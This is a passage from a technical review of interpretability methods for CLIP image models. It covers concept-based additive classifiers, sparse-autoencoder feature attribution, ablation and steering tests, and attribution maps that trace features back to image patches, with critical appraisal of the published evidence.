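Suppose a classifier of this kind has to choose between "zebra" and "horse" for the zebra photograph, using only three concepts with the following made-up numbers.

| Concept | Activation | Weight for "zebra" | Contribution to "zebra" | Weight for "horse" | Contribution to "horse" |
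|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2.0 | 1.5 | +3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Mane | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| Dry grass | 1.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Constant | | | −0.5 | | +0.2 |
| Score | | | 3.2 | | −0.3 |

Setting stripes to zero lowers the zebra score by exactly 3.0, however much grass there is. The gradient is the weight, 1.5, and multiplying it by the activation also gives 3.0. Integrated gradients starting from zero give 3.0 too, so methods that give different results on CLIP give the same result here. The effects also add up, so removing stripes and grass together lowers the score by 3.3.

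In a model like this, a dataset-level figure carries over to single images, because one unit of stripes adds 1.5 to the zebra score in every image. The contribution still depends on the chosen output and baseline, as it does in CLIP. For example, stripes add 3.0 to the zebra score but 5.0 to its lead over "horse".

### Building the sum from words or from SAE features

Early concept bottleneck models needed training images with human-labelled concepts. Later versions used a language model to list concepts for each class, but *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2026) argues that this assumes we already know which concepts the network has learned. Two methods from 2024 needed neither labelled concepts nor a separate list for each task.

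Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, write CLIP's image vector as a mixture of word vectors. Their vocabulary contains 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in image captions, and CLIP's text encoder turns each one into a vector. If $z$ is the image vector and $C$ is a matrix with the word vectors as its columns, SpLiCE looks for the weights $w$ that minimise:

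$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i w_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

This is close to the training objective of an SAE, but the directions are fixed and already have names, and the software solves for the weights separately for each image. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. They also subtract one average vector from the image vectors and another from the word vectors, since CLIP places images and text in different regions of the space. In their main experiments, they describe each image with 5 to 20 words.

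To score the mixture against a text, SpLiCE adds the average image vector back and takes the cosine. The cosine again divides by the length of the resulting vector, which depends on all the words together. But this length is the same for every text, so it cannot change which class scores highest, and the words' contributions to that choice add up exactly.

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan et al., 2024) instead trains an SAE on CLIP's image vectors, names each feature after the closest of 20,000 common English words, and then trains a linear classifier on the feature activations. The classifier doesn't use the SAE's decoder, so the reconstruction error does not appear in the sum. For one photograph of a crosswalk, the largest contributions the paper shows are +1.26 for "street", +0.75 for "intersection", +0.70 for "chinatown" and +0.48 for "sunlight".

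### Three designs from 2026

Rao and colleagues' classifier needs labelled images to learn its weights, and it only covers the classes in its training set. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, get the weights from the name of the class, so their method, EZPC, can handle new classes. They multiply CLIP's image vector $v$ and text vector $t$ by the same matrix $A$, which has one column per concept, and compute:

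$$s = \sum_j (vA)_j\,(tA)_j$$

A concept contributes a lot when both the image and the class name activate it strongly. The columns of $A$ start as CLIP's text vectors for phrases such as "has feathers". Training then adjusts them to make the class probabilities match CLIP's while keeping each column close to its phrase.

These aims conflict. If the columns stay exactly at their phrases, the contributions still add up exactly, but accuracy on a set of 100 ImageNet classes is about 1 percent for the classes used in training and zero for the rest. When matching CLIP is weighted heavily, accuracy is as good as CLIP's, but unrelated concepts appear in the explanations. At the compromise Ozdemir and colleagues chose for this dataset, the average cosine between a column and its phrase is 0.65, which they take as evidence that the concepts kept their meaning. But two different phrases from their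 list have an average cosine of 0.69, so 0.65 is not close by CLIP's standards. It would be more convincing to check whether each column is closer to its own phrase than to the others.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use an SAE only to find candidate concepts. A multimodal language model describes the images that activate each feature most, and a language model condenses the descriptions into phrases and scores their quality. An algorithm then selects phrases whose text vectors can together rebuild CLIP's image vectors. Each image vector $I$ becomes a weighted sum of phrase vectors $c_j$ plus a remainder $\varepsilon$. Gong and colleagues discard the remainder and pass the rest to a linear classifier with weights $W$ and constants $b$:

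$$I = \sum_j w_j c_j + \varepsilon, \qquad s = \sum_j w_j\,(W^{\top} c_j) + b$$

In PCBM-ReD, the contribution of a phrase is its weight in the image, $w_j$, times a fixed number for each class.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, train a new CLIP model that is sparse from the start. They make two changes to ordinary training, giving the final vectors 55,296 entries instead of 768 and setting negative entries to zero. After training on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, only 0.66 percent of the entries are active, or about 365 per vector. The similarity score is then a sum of products, one for each feature active in both the image and the text, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The model needs no SAE, so there is no reconstruction error. But removing a feature also changes the vectors' lengths, so the score does not fall by exactly that feature's share.

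### How much accuracy survives

All five methods have results on ImageNet. They use different encoders and test conditions, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Method | Reported by | Condition | Ordinary CLIP (%) | Additive model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE | Bhalla and colleagues | Zero-shot, 512 words per image | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| Discover-then-Name | Rao and colleagues | Linear classifier trained on labels | 80.2 | 79.5 |
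| EZPC | Ozdemir and colleagues | Zero-shot, average over seen and unseen classes | 53.0 | 48.1 |
| PCBM-ReD | Gong and colleagues | Linear classifier trained on labels | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| Sparse CLIP | Qin and colleagues | Zero-shot, both models trained from scratch | 78.0 | 77.1 |

The losses are small except for EZPC's, but EZPC stays within about one point of CLIP on the other four datasets that Ozdemir and colleagues tried. Sparse CLIP beats its dense counterpart by half a point on average across six standard classification sets, but it is worse at retrieval. Given a caption, it ranks the right picture first 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 45.5 percent for the dense model. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the wider final layer adds 14 percent more parameters to the image encoder, and that the gains may come from the extra parameters rather than from sparsity.

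Two of the best results depend on very long lists of concepts. SpLiCE matches CLIP on ImageNet with 512 words per image, the same as the number of entries in the CLIP vector it rebuilds. With 20 to 35 words, a length someone might read, it equals CLIP on STL10 but drops from 92 to 83 percent on VOC 2007. Gong and colleagues say they want only a few key concepts per image, but their search for the number of non-zero weights starts at 650. Their encoder's image vectors have 768 entries, and 650 independent directions can rebuild most of almost any vector of that size. High accuracy with this many concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones.

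EZPC and CLIP can also predict different classes even when their accuracy is similar. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, EZPC's accuracy is half a percentage point below CLIP's, but their predictions differ on about one image in five. On the full ImageNet, they differ on 28 percent of images. In these cases, EZPC's explanation is exact for its own prediction but doesn't explain CLIP's.

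### What the tests of single explanations measure

Ozdemir and colleagues tested EZPC's explanations by removing concepts. Deleting the ten largest contributions changed the predicted class for 16.9 percent of 5,000 images, while deleting ten random ones changed it for 1.4 percent. They conclude that CLIP causally uses these concepts, but they only subtracted terms from EZPC's own sum and never ran CLIP with anything altered. Deleting terms always lowers that sum by their total, so deleting the largest terms must lower it the most. A top-ten list also probably leaves out most of the explanation, because an average image has 490 contributions above 0.01, totaling at least 4.9, while the ten largest total only 0.23 on average.

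Other tests use human ratings. Bhalla and colleagues showed participants 20 correctly classified ImageNet pictures, each with its six most important concepts. Participants rated SpLiCE's lists as more relevant to the image and more informative than those of two earlier methods. Gong and colleagues had 39 volunteers judge whether the concepts were visible, whether they described the picture, and whether they had a clear causal link to the predicted class. PCBM-ReD scored best overall, though not on food. These ratings help determine whether people can make sense of an explanation, but the volunteers saw only a picture, a prediction and a short list, so they could not tell whether the listed concepts had produced the prediction.

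Another problem with PCBM-ReD is that it drops "shortcut" concepts, such as those describing the background, because its language model gives them low scores. If the classifier relies on dry grass to recognise zebras, there may be no grass concept left to reveal it. The remaining phrases span most of the space, so information about the grass can still affect the prediction, but it would be attributed to other concepts, and the explanation might look more sensible to a volunteer than it should.

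The tests that could most easily have failed measured results over whole datasets. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water, then tested it on mixed backgrounds. Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy from 71.3 to 86.6 percent for landbirds on water, and from 57.5 to 71.3 percent for waterbirds on land. Accuracy would not have risen if those concepts had mostly carried information about the background. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in photographs of faces, and accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 percent, while accuracy on gender fell by one point. Qin and colleagues measured how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another, and changed features to steer the output of an attached language model. None of these tests establishes that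 the list of contributions for a single photograph is correct.

### Explaining a replacement model

The exact contributions apply to the new model, not the original CLIP. The difference between two class scores in the original CLIP can also be written as an exact sum, because both scores are divided by the same image vector length. But that sum includes a few constants and the SAE's reconstruction error, which doesn't correspond to any named concept. SpLiCE, Discover-then-Name and PCBM-ReD get a sum of named concepts by leaving out the unnamed part.

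The part of the original vector that SpLiCE fails to rebuild may be large. Bhalla and colleagues found that SpLiCE's rebuilt vectors often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than vectors rebuilt from random directions. They attribute the mismatch to information unrelated to meaning, and SpLiCE's good zero-shot accuracy supports this explanation on average. For a single image, though, the missing part could have determined the prediction.

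Defenders can reply that the additive model can replace the original. Bhalla and colleagues propose replacing CLIP's vectors with SpLiCE's "to ensure full transparency", and Gong and colleagues argue that a model interpretable by design is better than an explanation added afterwards, which may not reflect how the model works. If a clinic deploys the additive classifier, its contributions explain the decisions that patients receive. The additive model can also be nearly as fast as the original. EZPC takes 5.9 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.8 for CLIP alone.

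This is a good reply for anyone who can choose their model and accept the loss in accuracy, but it does not help someone who wants to know why an existing image search built on CLIP returned a certain photograph. Qin and colleagues say that insights from Sparse CLIP do not transfer directly to existing dense models. Mahajan (2026) stresses in *Discover-then-name* that her team's method uses concepts CLIP has already learned, which links it to the original model. But the classifier learns its weights from labelled images, so the weights show how the new classifier uses those concepts, not how CLIP's similarity score uses them.

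### Exact contributions from wrong activations

Even in a deployed additive model, only the step from activations to score is exact. CLIP's encoder still produces the activations, and it is as opaque as before. In the three-concept example, the stripes activation of 2.0 might come from the shadow of a fence. The contribution would still be exactly +3.0, but it would be false to say that the zebra's stripes raised the score.

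The published examples include milder cases. For pictures of the sea, EZPC's top concepts include a hammock and a paddleboard that Ozdemir and colleagues could not see in the image. SpLiCE describes curly-coated retrievers as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", though the picture need not contain a poodle. Rao and colleagues found "toaster" among the concepts for a junkyard, apparently because of a corroded surface, and "everest" for a glacier. They interpret such concepts as resemblances, in that the glacier looks like Everest. This is reasonable, but the same list also contains concepts meant literally, and the size of a contribution does not show which are which. Sometimes the activation is correct and the concept is misnamed.

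Checking activations requires comparing them with what is in the pictures. Rao and colleagues did this on a small scale with SUNAttributes, a set of scene photographs that people have labelled with attributes. They measured the overlap between their concepts and the labels with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number found in either. Their concepts scored 18.3 out of 100, compared with 22.0 for using CLIP to match the attribute names to images. Some of the mismatch may come from forcing general-purpose features into a fixed list of attributes. Still, a classifier could add up activations like these exactly and give a misleading account of many individual photographs.

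## What happens when features are switched off or on

Researchers can check a CLIP feature's attribution score by removing the feature and running the model again, but they rarely check single scores this way. Instead, they rank the features by attribution score, remove or restore them in that order, and average the results over thousands of images. The average is a fairly good measure of how well a method works in general, but a much weaker guide to whether it is right about a particular photograph.

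### How to read the curves

A deletion test starts with all the features in place and sets them to zero one by one, in order of attribution score, highest first. The experimenter records the model's output after each removal, and it should fall quickly if the ranking is good. An insertion test starts with every feature at zero and restores them in the same order. In this test, the output should rise quickly if the ranking is good.

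The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is roughly the average output over all the steps. A smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one for insertion. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025), which applies both tests to image regions, also subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single figure. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which credits the tests to Petsiuk and colleagues, instead plots how often the model switches to another prediction, so a larger area is better for deletion and a smaller one for insertion.

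In the toy case with three features, the image vector is (6, 2, 3) and the score is 0.743. Exact ablation ranks feature 1 first and feature 2 second. Removing them in that order lowers the score to 0.444 and then 0, so the average of the three scores is 0.396. Activation times gradient ranks feature 2 first because it gives feature 1 a negative attribution. Removing features in its order lowers the score to 0.537 and then 0, for an average of 0.427. A lower average is better, so the deletion test correctly ranks exact ablation higher, but the difference is small given that activation times gradient gets the sign of the most important feature wrong.

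Deletion and insertion tests use only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave both curves unchanged. A good result is therefore stronger evidence for a ranking, such as "the stripes mattered more than the grass", than for an exact value, such as "the stripes contributed 0.03".

The curves also include interactions between features that the scores do not describe. The experimenter computes the scores once, on the intact image, but every removal after the first changes a token that is already missing features. In the toy case, removing feature 2 causes a drop of 0.206 if feature 1 is present and 0.444 if feature 1 has already been removed.

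### Six rankings of CLIP's features

Dreyer and colleagues ran the most direct test of attribution scores for CLIP. They used the ViT-L/14 model with their SAE on the last class token (30,000 features, 64 of them active). They took 50 images from each of the first 100 ImageNet classes and used the name of the correct class as the text. For each image, they removed the ten highest-ranked features one at a time and recorded the similarity score.

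They compared six ways of ranking the features:

- activation times gradient
- activation times Logit Lens, which leaves out the correction term
- Logit Lens alone
- activation alone
- integrated gradients with ten steps
- a random order of the active features

Dreyer and colleagues say that activation times gradient "consistently" gives the largest drop in deletion and the fastest recovery in insertion, but their detailed deletion results are more mixed. They describe activation times Logit Lens as comparable to activation times gradient and integrated gradients, and find that integrated gradients generally does best once many features are removed.

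They ran deletion twice, once with a separate ranking for each image and once with a ranking averaged over each class. With similarity expressed as a percentage, the area under the curve for activation times Logit Lens was 16.60 per image and 17.53 per class, compared with 16.85 and 17.74 for integrated gradients. Logit Lens alone scored 20.02 both times, and a random order scored above 25. Deleting ten well-chosen features out of 64 therefore lowers the average similarity along the curve by about a third compared with deleting ten random ones. Most of this benefit comes from combining a feature's activation with its match to the text. The correction term seems to add little to the ranking.

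The correction term matters more in insertion, where activation times Logit Lens often performs worse. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that alignment with the text and interactions between features matter more than activation in the first few steps. This makes sense because each of the few features present then makes up a large part of the image vector and strongly affects its direction.

The comparison leaves out exact ablation, which by definition finds the best first feature to remove. Including it would have shown how much worse the estimates that take less compute are. The test also tracks only the score for the correct class, not its lead over other classes.

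The standard errors are only 0.01 for each area, but they measure the precision of an average. We can't tell from them how many of the 5,000 images had a good ranking.

### One picture, one class or any picture

Comparing per-image scores with scores averaged over a class tests claims about single images more directly. For the class version, Dreyer and colleagues averaged each feature's attribution over the 50 images of a class and removed the same top features from all of them. With activation × Logit Lens and with integrated gradients, the two versions differ by about 0.9 points, and both beat removing features in random order by roughly eight points. Logit Lens by itself gives the same result in both versions because its scores don't depend on the image.

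A generic list of features for zebra pictures thus works almost as well in this test as a list made for the particular picture. This suggests that class-level patterns apply to most members of the class, but also that a method can do well in a deletion test without capturing anything specific to the image. The score of a zebra behind a fence might depend heavily on unusual features, yet a few such pictures would barely change the average. The class averages also had an advantage, because they included the images on which Dreyer and colleagues tested them.

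Dreyer and colleagues also removed features from the pictures of each class using attributions averaged over 500 randomly chosen images instead. With these scores, every method that depends on the reference images did much worse, and Logit Lens did best.

This is probably because ImageNet has a thousand classes, so 500 images drawn from all of them would include an average of only 0.5 images per class. A feature for zebra stripes would be inactive in nearly all of them and get an average attribution close to zero, even though it matters a great deal in an image of a zebra. Logit Lens avoids this problem because it doesn't use the images.

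Whether Logit Lens is better or worse than activation times gradient depends on which images the scores are computed on. To explain a prediction for a single image, it makes sense to compute the attribution on that image. If only averages are available, they should at least come from similar images.

### Removing features chosen by class

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, removed features one layer earlier and chose them without attribution scores. Their SAE, PatchSAE, has 49,152 features and is applied to all 197 tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16 (196 patches and the class token) after the eleventh of twelve layers. For each class, they counted how often each feature was active across the patches of the training images and listed the features with the highest counts. They then either kept only the listed features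 or removed only those, and ran the rest of CLIP.

Lim and colleagues got 64.82 percent accuracy on ImageNet with every feature on, compared with 68.25 percent for the original activations. Accuracy fell to 0.1 percent with every feature off, the same as random guessing among a thousand classes. Removing a class's most frequent features sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random features had little effect until the number became large.

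Removing random features is a weak control, because most of the 49,152 features are inactive in any given picture and removing an inactive feature does nothing. In a more convincing control, Lim and colleagues removed features that are frequently active across all the classes in a dataset, and this too had little effect at first. The features that are common in one class therefore carry information that helps distinguish that class from others.

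This result is about groups of features and classes of images. It does not show that a feature on the zebra list affected the score of one zebra photograph:

- The feature may be inactive in that photograph.
- It may be on the list only because zebras usually stand in grass, since Lim and colleagues selected features by how often they were active and not by their effect.
- Another feature removed at the same time may have caused the whole change.

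Even running the test on a single photograph would show only whether the list as a whole mattered. The lists also depend on knowing the correct class. Keeping only the features typical of zebras makes "zebra" a more likely answer partly because the label determined which features to keep.

Another experiment by Lim and colleagues shows that two models can have much the same active features for an image and still make different predictions. They applied the same SAE to MaPLe, a version of CLIP adapted to new tasks by adding learned tokens to both encoders. On half the classes of a flower dataset, the adaptation raised accuracy from 56.3 to 88.1 percent, but the features most active for each class hardly changed. On average, about 11 features per class ranked high both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 per class moved from low to high. One reason may be that adaptation also changed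 the text vectors, so the same image features matched different class names.

Joseph and colleagues chose features by cue instead of by class. To find features for written words, they compared ordinary images with copies that had misleading text added, and kept the features that were more active on the copies. They then added features with similar decoder directions and set the resulting 495 features, out of 49,152, to zero. On one set of photographs with misleading text, accuracy rose from 54 to 79 percent, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points. The small loss suggests that removing these features mostly affected how the model processes text.

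Other cues were harder to remove. When Joseph and colleagues removed features for land and water backgrounds from bird photographs, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 22.4 to 24.6 percent at the best layer and did not improve at seven of the twelve layers. Allowing accuracy in the other groups to drop by up to four percent raised the best result for that group to 36.6 percent.

The same removal could test whether these features caused a mistake on a single photograph. If CLIP classifies a dog with "tiger" written across it as a tiger, but as a dog once the 495 features are off, then those features together caused the mistake. Finding out which of them mattered would take further removals.

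### Turning features up

Steering means setting a feature to a chosen activation. In an experiment with very high activations, Joseph and colleagues gave each feature a steerability score. They squared the change in each word's probability, averaged it over images and summed the results over all words. A feature that moves all the probability onto one word scores about 1, while one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1. They count a feature as steerable if it scores above 0.1.

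In the deeper layers, 10 to 15 percent of features pass this threshold. Of the 12,000 tested in the last layer, about 100 could move nearly all the probability to one word. A feature for dragons moved it to "dragon", but one labeled "apache" spread its effect over helicopter-related words, such as "aircraft" and "rescue".

These results come from an activation of 150, which Joseph and colleagues chose because higher values made no further difference. The algebra of the similarity score suggests why. As one feature on the last class token grows, it makes up more of the image vector, until the rest of the picture no longer affects the score and the score approaches the feature's Logit Lens value. Extreme steering in the last layer therefore shows which words a feature matches, but removes the context of the individual picture.

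In the toy case, the effect of feature 1 depends heavily on the value it is set to. Its actual activation is 6, and the other two features stay unchanged.

| Activation of feature 1 | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.725 |
| 6 (actual) | 0.743 |
| 12 | 0.702 |
| 150 | 0.610 |

Switching the feature off would suggest that it raises the score, but doubling it would suggest the opposite. A report of a steering experiment therefore needs to give the strength used, and preferably results for several strengths, including some within the feature's normal range.

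Strong interventions can also ruin the picture they are meant to change. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares several ways of steering patch features by reconstructing a picture after each change. Steering along a direction taken from the model's ordinary activations altered more than the intended appearance even at moderate strengths, and caused severe colour shifts and visual artefacts at higher ones. The target feature's response then dropped because the reconstructed picture had collapsed. Steering along a combination of SAE features, weighted by activation, gave smoother changes. Because the comparison relies on example pictures, it is better evidence that strength matters than of which strengths are safe.

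Amplifying features can improve a model without revealing which features mattered. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, amplified all of an image's active features by the same factor. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.1 points across three datasets and two CLIP models. They show that amplifying the features this way amounts to moving the image's token away from the average token, plus a term for the SAE's reconstruction error, so the gain can't be credited to any single feature.

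They then used the correct labels of similar images to choose which features to amplify, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 64.0 to 85.4 percent. The same procedure without an SAE reached 84.1 percent, so most of the improvement probably came from the labels. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the features most useful for reconstruction are often not the most useful for prediction. That is plausible, but their experiment supports it only indirectly.

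### What zeroing leaves behind

Removing a feature may leave a token that no photograph would produce. On the last class token, this is unlikely to cause strange behaviour because so few steps remain. At an earlier layer, the remaining attention layers have to process something unlike anything in their training, which may cause part of the change in the output. If a feature is active in almost every picture, setting it to its average activation instead of zero can make the change more natural.

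If an experimenter replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and removes a feature from that, both the missing feature and the reconstruction error change the output. The error alone lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in Lim and colleagues' experiments, and the drop can be much larger. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures, Chatzoudis and colleagues found that replacing activations with reconstructions reduced CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 56.6 percent to between 30.6 and 39.5 percent, depending on the SAE version.

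One solution is to add the reconstruction error back after the edit, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) does for language models. This keeps the rest of the model's input intact, but the error may contain some information about stripes, which would remain after the stripe feature is removed. Another solution is to compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one.

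Other features can also carry the same information as the ablated one. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas in language models, uses steering instead of ablation for this reason, and because the model can recover the information from another token. According to the study, ablation understates a feature's role, but steering takes the model outside its normal range.

Suppose that the SAE in the toy case had split feature 1 into two features with the same direction and an activation of 3 each. Removing either one would lower the score by only 0.018, but removing both would lower it by 0.299. Single removals would suggest that neither matters much, and both would rank below feature 2, which costs 0.206. The image and the model's output are exactly the same as before, and only the SAE's way of dividing up the vector has changed. (Whether two training runs divide it in the same way is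 a separate question.)

A large drop in the score can also mislead, because the ablation may have damaged the model generally. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures this in a small artificial model whose true features are known. It divides an ablation's effect on its intended target by its average effect on everything else, and treats a ratio near 1 as no better than general damage. A similar check in CLIP would compare the drop for "zebra" with the drops for unrelated texts such as "teapot". If all the scores fell by about the same amount, it would be misleading to say that the feature specifically supported "zebra".

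### A comparison with measured effects in GPT-2

Deletion tests check the ranking of features. Another test compares attribution scores directly with the effects of changing one feature at a time. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) reports this comparison for the language model GPT-2 Small, using an SAE with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews. SHAP scores a feature by its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the features.

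The attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects. For a small neural classifier trained on 116 features, the rank correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and a gradient method were 0.42 to 0.80. The correlation between SHAP's scores and the size of each feature's effect under steering was 0.28, and no method reliably predicted whether a feature pushed towards a positive or a negative review. Agreement between methods on a list of important features is therefore weak evidence that the list is right, because related formulas can share errors.

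However, the attribution scores were computed for the classifier's output, while the interventions measured GPT-2's own preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this measure to test whether the features matter to the language model itself. But the classifier may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses for this choice, so the scores could be correct for the classifier and still disagree with the interventions. Dreyer and colleagues compare scores and feature removals on the same CLIP output, which is a fairer test of the formulas.

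Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared scores for single sentences with scores averaged over many. Among the features active in a sentence, the averages were better at predicting which would have large effects. For the neural classifier, their correlation with effect size was 0.37, compared with 0.08 for the single-sentence scores. For a linear classifier, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The averages tended to get the direction of the effect wrong, with a correlation of −0.44. The single-sentence scores did better, but at 0.09 they were only slightly better than chance. If CLIP behaves similarly, a dataset average could identify an important feature and still be wrong about whether it raised the score of a particular photograph.

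Xie and Al-Moubayed's last test used 100 pairs of sentences with known differences. They either added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. These edits changed the text, whereas Dreyer and colleagues inserted and deleted features. Xie and Al-Moubayed checked whether the attribution scores picked out the features whose activations had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.792 for added clauses and 0.520 for deleted words. Its correlation with the effects of ablation was also higher for added clauses (0.54) than for deleted words (0.25).

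They suggest that deleting a word slightly changes many features, and warn that an ablation with no effect does not prove that no feature is responsible. The ablation may also have no effect for the simpler reason that the word's features are already at zero once the word is deleted, so setting them to zero again changes nothing.

In CLIP, both exact ablation and activation times gradient give every inactive feature an attribution score of zero, so neither can attribute a horse photograph's low "zebra" score to its lack of stripes. Testing that explanation requires switching the stripe feature on, at a level typical of zebra photographs, and measuring how much the "zebra" score rises.

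## Which parts of the image drive a feature

Attribution scores on CLIP's last class token cannot locate the stripes in a zebra photograph. With an SAE on patch tokens, researchers usually locate them using a heat map of the feature's activation. The map shows where the feature is active, but in the later layers of a vision transformer, those patches may not be the ones that made it active.

### What a heat map shows

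Software draws the map by running the SAE on every patch token and colouring each patch by the feature's activation in its token. People also use these maps to name features by looking at the brightest patches in the images that activate a feature most and deciding what those patches have in common.

Both uses assume that a token still describes its own patch. This is roughly true in the first layers, but information can move between tokens at every layer, so by layer 22 of a 24-layer model it can have moved 22 times.

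Suppose a photograph has only three patches, showing a zebra's flank, grass and sky, and that the flank contains 10 units of "stripes" and the others none. In one attention step, the flank's token takes 20 percent of its content from the flank, the grass token takes 70 percent and the sky token 10 percent. A feature that measures the stripe content of each token would then behave like this:

| Token | Activation | Activation with the flank covered | Activation with the grass covered |
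|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Grass | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Sky | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The heat map is brightest on the grass. Yet covering the grass changes nothing, while covering the flank switches the feature off everywhere. (In a real model, covering a patch would also change the attention weights, which stay fixed here.)

The heat map still correctly shows which tokens contain the feature. Someone who wants to remove the stripe feature at this layer needs to know that most of it is in the grass token. But that doesn't mean the feature responds to grass.

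### Tracing an activation back to the image

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, propose a method they call Causal Feature Explanation. It treats a feature's activation as the output to explain, in the same way that other methods treat a similarity score:

1. Run the picture through CLIP up to the chosen layer, apply the SAE, and find the token where the feature is most active.
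2. Take the feature's activation in that token, which is a single number, and trace it backwards through the SAE's encoder and all of CLIP's earlier layers.
3. Give each image patch a score for how much it contributed to that number.

Han and colleagues call the resulting map of scores the feature's effective receptive field. In the three-patch example, all the weight in the grass token's map would be on the flank.

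For the second step, they mainly use AttnLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention. Relevance propagation starts with the activation and works back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much they contributed. They also try plain gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates each patch's contribution by running the model on many copies of the image with different patches hidden.

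An insertion test on the image itself checks the maps. It starts with a blank image, adds the original patches in order of score, and records how quickly the feature's activation returns. CLIP processes each new version from the beginning. The baseline is the same test with patches added in order of heat map brightness.

Han and colleagues ran this on CLIP ViT-L/14, with a separate SAE for every layer, each trained on 500 million patches from ImageNet. They used Matryoshka SAEs, which are also trained to reconstruct the activations from smaller subsets of their features. Across the layers, inserting patches in order of attribution restored the activation faster than inserting them in order of brightness, and AttnLRP did best. Attribution gave a modest gain even for features whose heat maps already looked sensible. The paper's text doesn't quantify the advantage.

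This is decent evidence that the attributed patches are usually enough to activate the feature, but weaker evidence that they are necessary. In a picture of two zebras, the patches showing one animal might fully restore the stripe feature, but the feature would stay active if that animal were covered because the other would still be visible. According to the abstract, the method is also better at suppressing activations, but the only experiments described use insertion. The heat map is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, since it was never meant to measure contributions.

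Researchers can check the map for a single image by covering each patch in turn and recording the feature's activation. ViT-L/14 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches, so this takes 256 runs, which is manageable for one disputed explanation but too many for thousands of features and images.

### Roaring faces, spilled pills and the number three

Han and colleagues report that the "roaring face" feature mentioned in their abstract requires eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Another feature, which they name "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor in one picture, but its attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere. They report that this feature is active only when the pills appear together with a frowning face.

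The maps support part of these claims. The floor did not cause the "Despair" activation if the insertion results hold for this picture, and the pills probably contributed to it. But one map can't establish the "only when" claim, which is about combinations of patches. Two patches can both get high scores because each raises the activation a little on its own, or because neither has any effect without the other. Telling these cases apart would require measuring the activation with the pills covered, with the face covered, and with both covered.

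To estimate how common misleading heat maps are, Han and colleagues looked at the first 100 features in each layer and counted those whose brightest patches did not match the attribution map. Before layer 9 they found few, all of them active only in the class token. The share peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22. With 100 features, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 9 to 22 percent, and they concede that the judgments are subjective. The first 100 features of a Matryoshka SAE may also be unusual, because training tends to put broad, common features first. Still, the heat map seems to be roughly right for most features, even in late layers, though it is hard to tell from the map alone when it is wrong.

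The same team repeated the CLIP experiments in a wider framework in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026). The framework's basic unit is a token's vector paired with its instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF), a map of the regions that produced the vector in that particular image. For example, the patches where feature 14 of layer 22 was most active seemed arbitrary. But the attribution maps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so "three" is a plausible name for the feature.

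Attribution maps are especially useful for features in the class token, which has no location in the image, so its activations can't be shown as a heat map. Kim and colleagues describe a class token feature whose attribution maps highlight green areas throughout the picture. Dreyer and colleagues' features are also in the class token, so attribution maps could show where the stripes were in the zebra photograph.

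Kim and colleagues also renamed the method from "Causal" to "Concept-Anchored" Feature Explanation, and write that their framework does not claim "formal causal identification". The weaker claim is sensible, because relevance propagation divides up an activation by rules, and its scores are estimates until someone changes the image and measures the effect.

### Features with local and global information

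*Beyond Semantics* approaches the same problem without attribution, by testing whether a feature's activation stays on the same content when the picture shifts slightly. If a feature responds to a zebra's ear, its activation should follow the ear, whereas a feature that summarises the whole scene may activate on any token.

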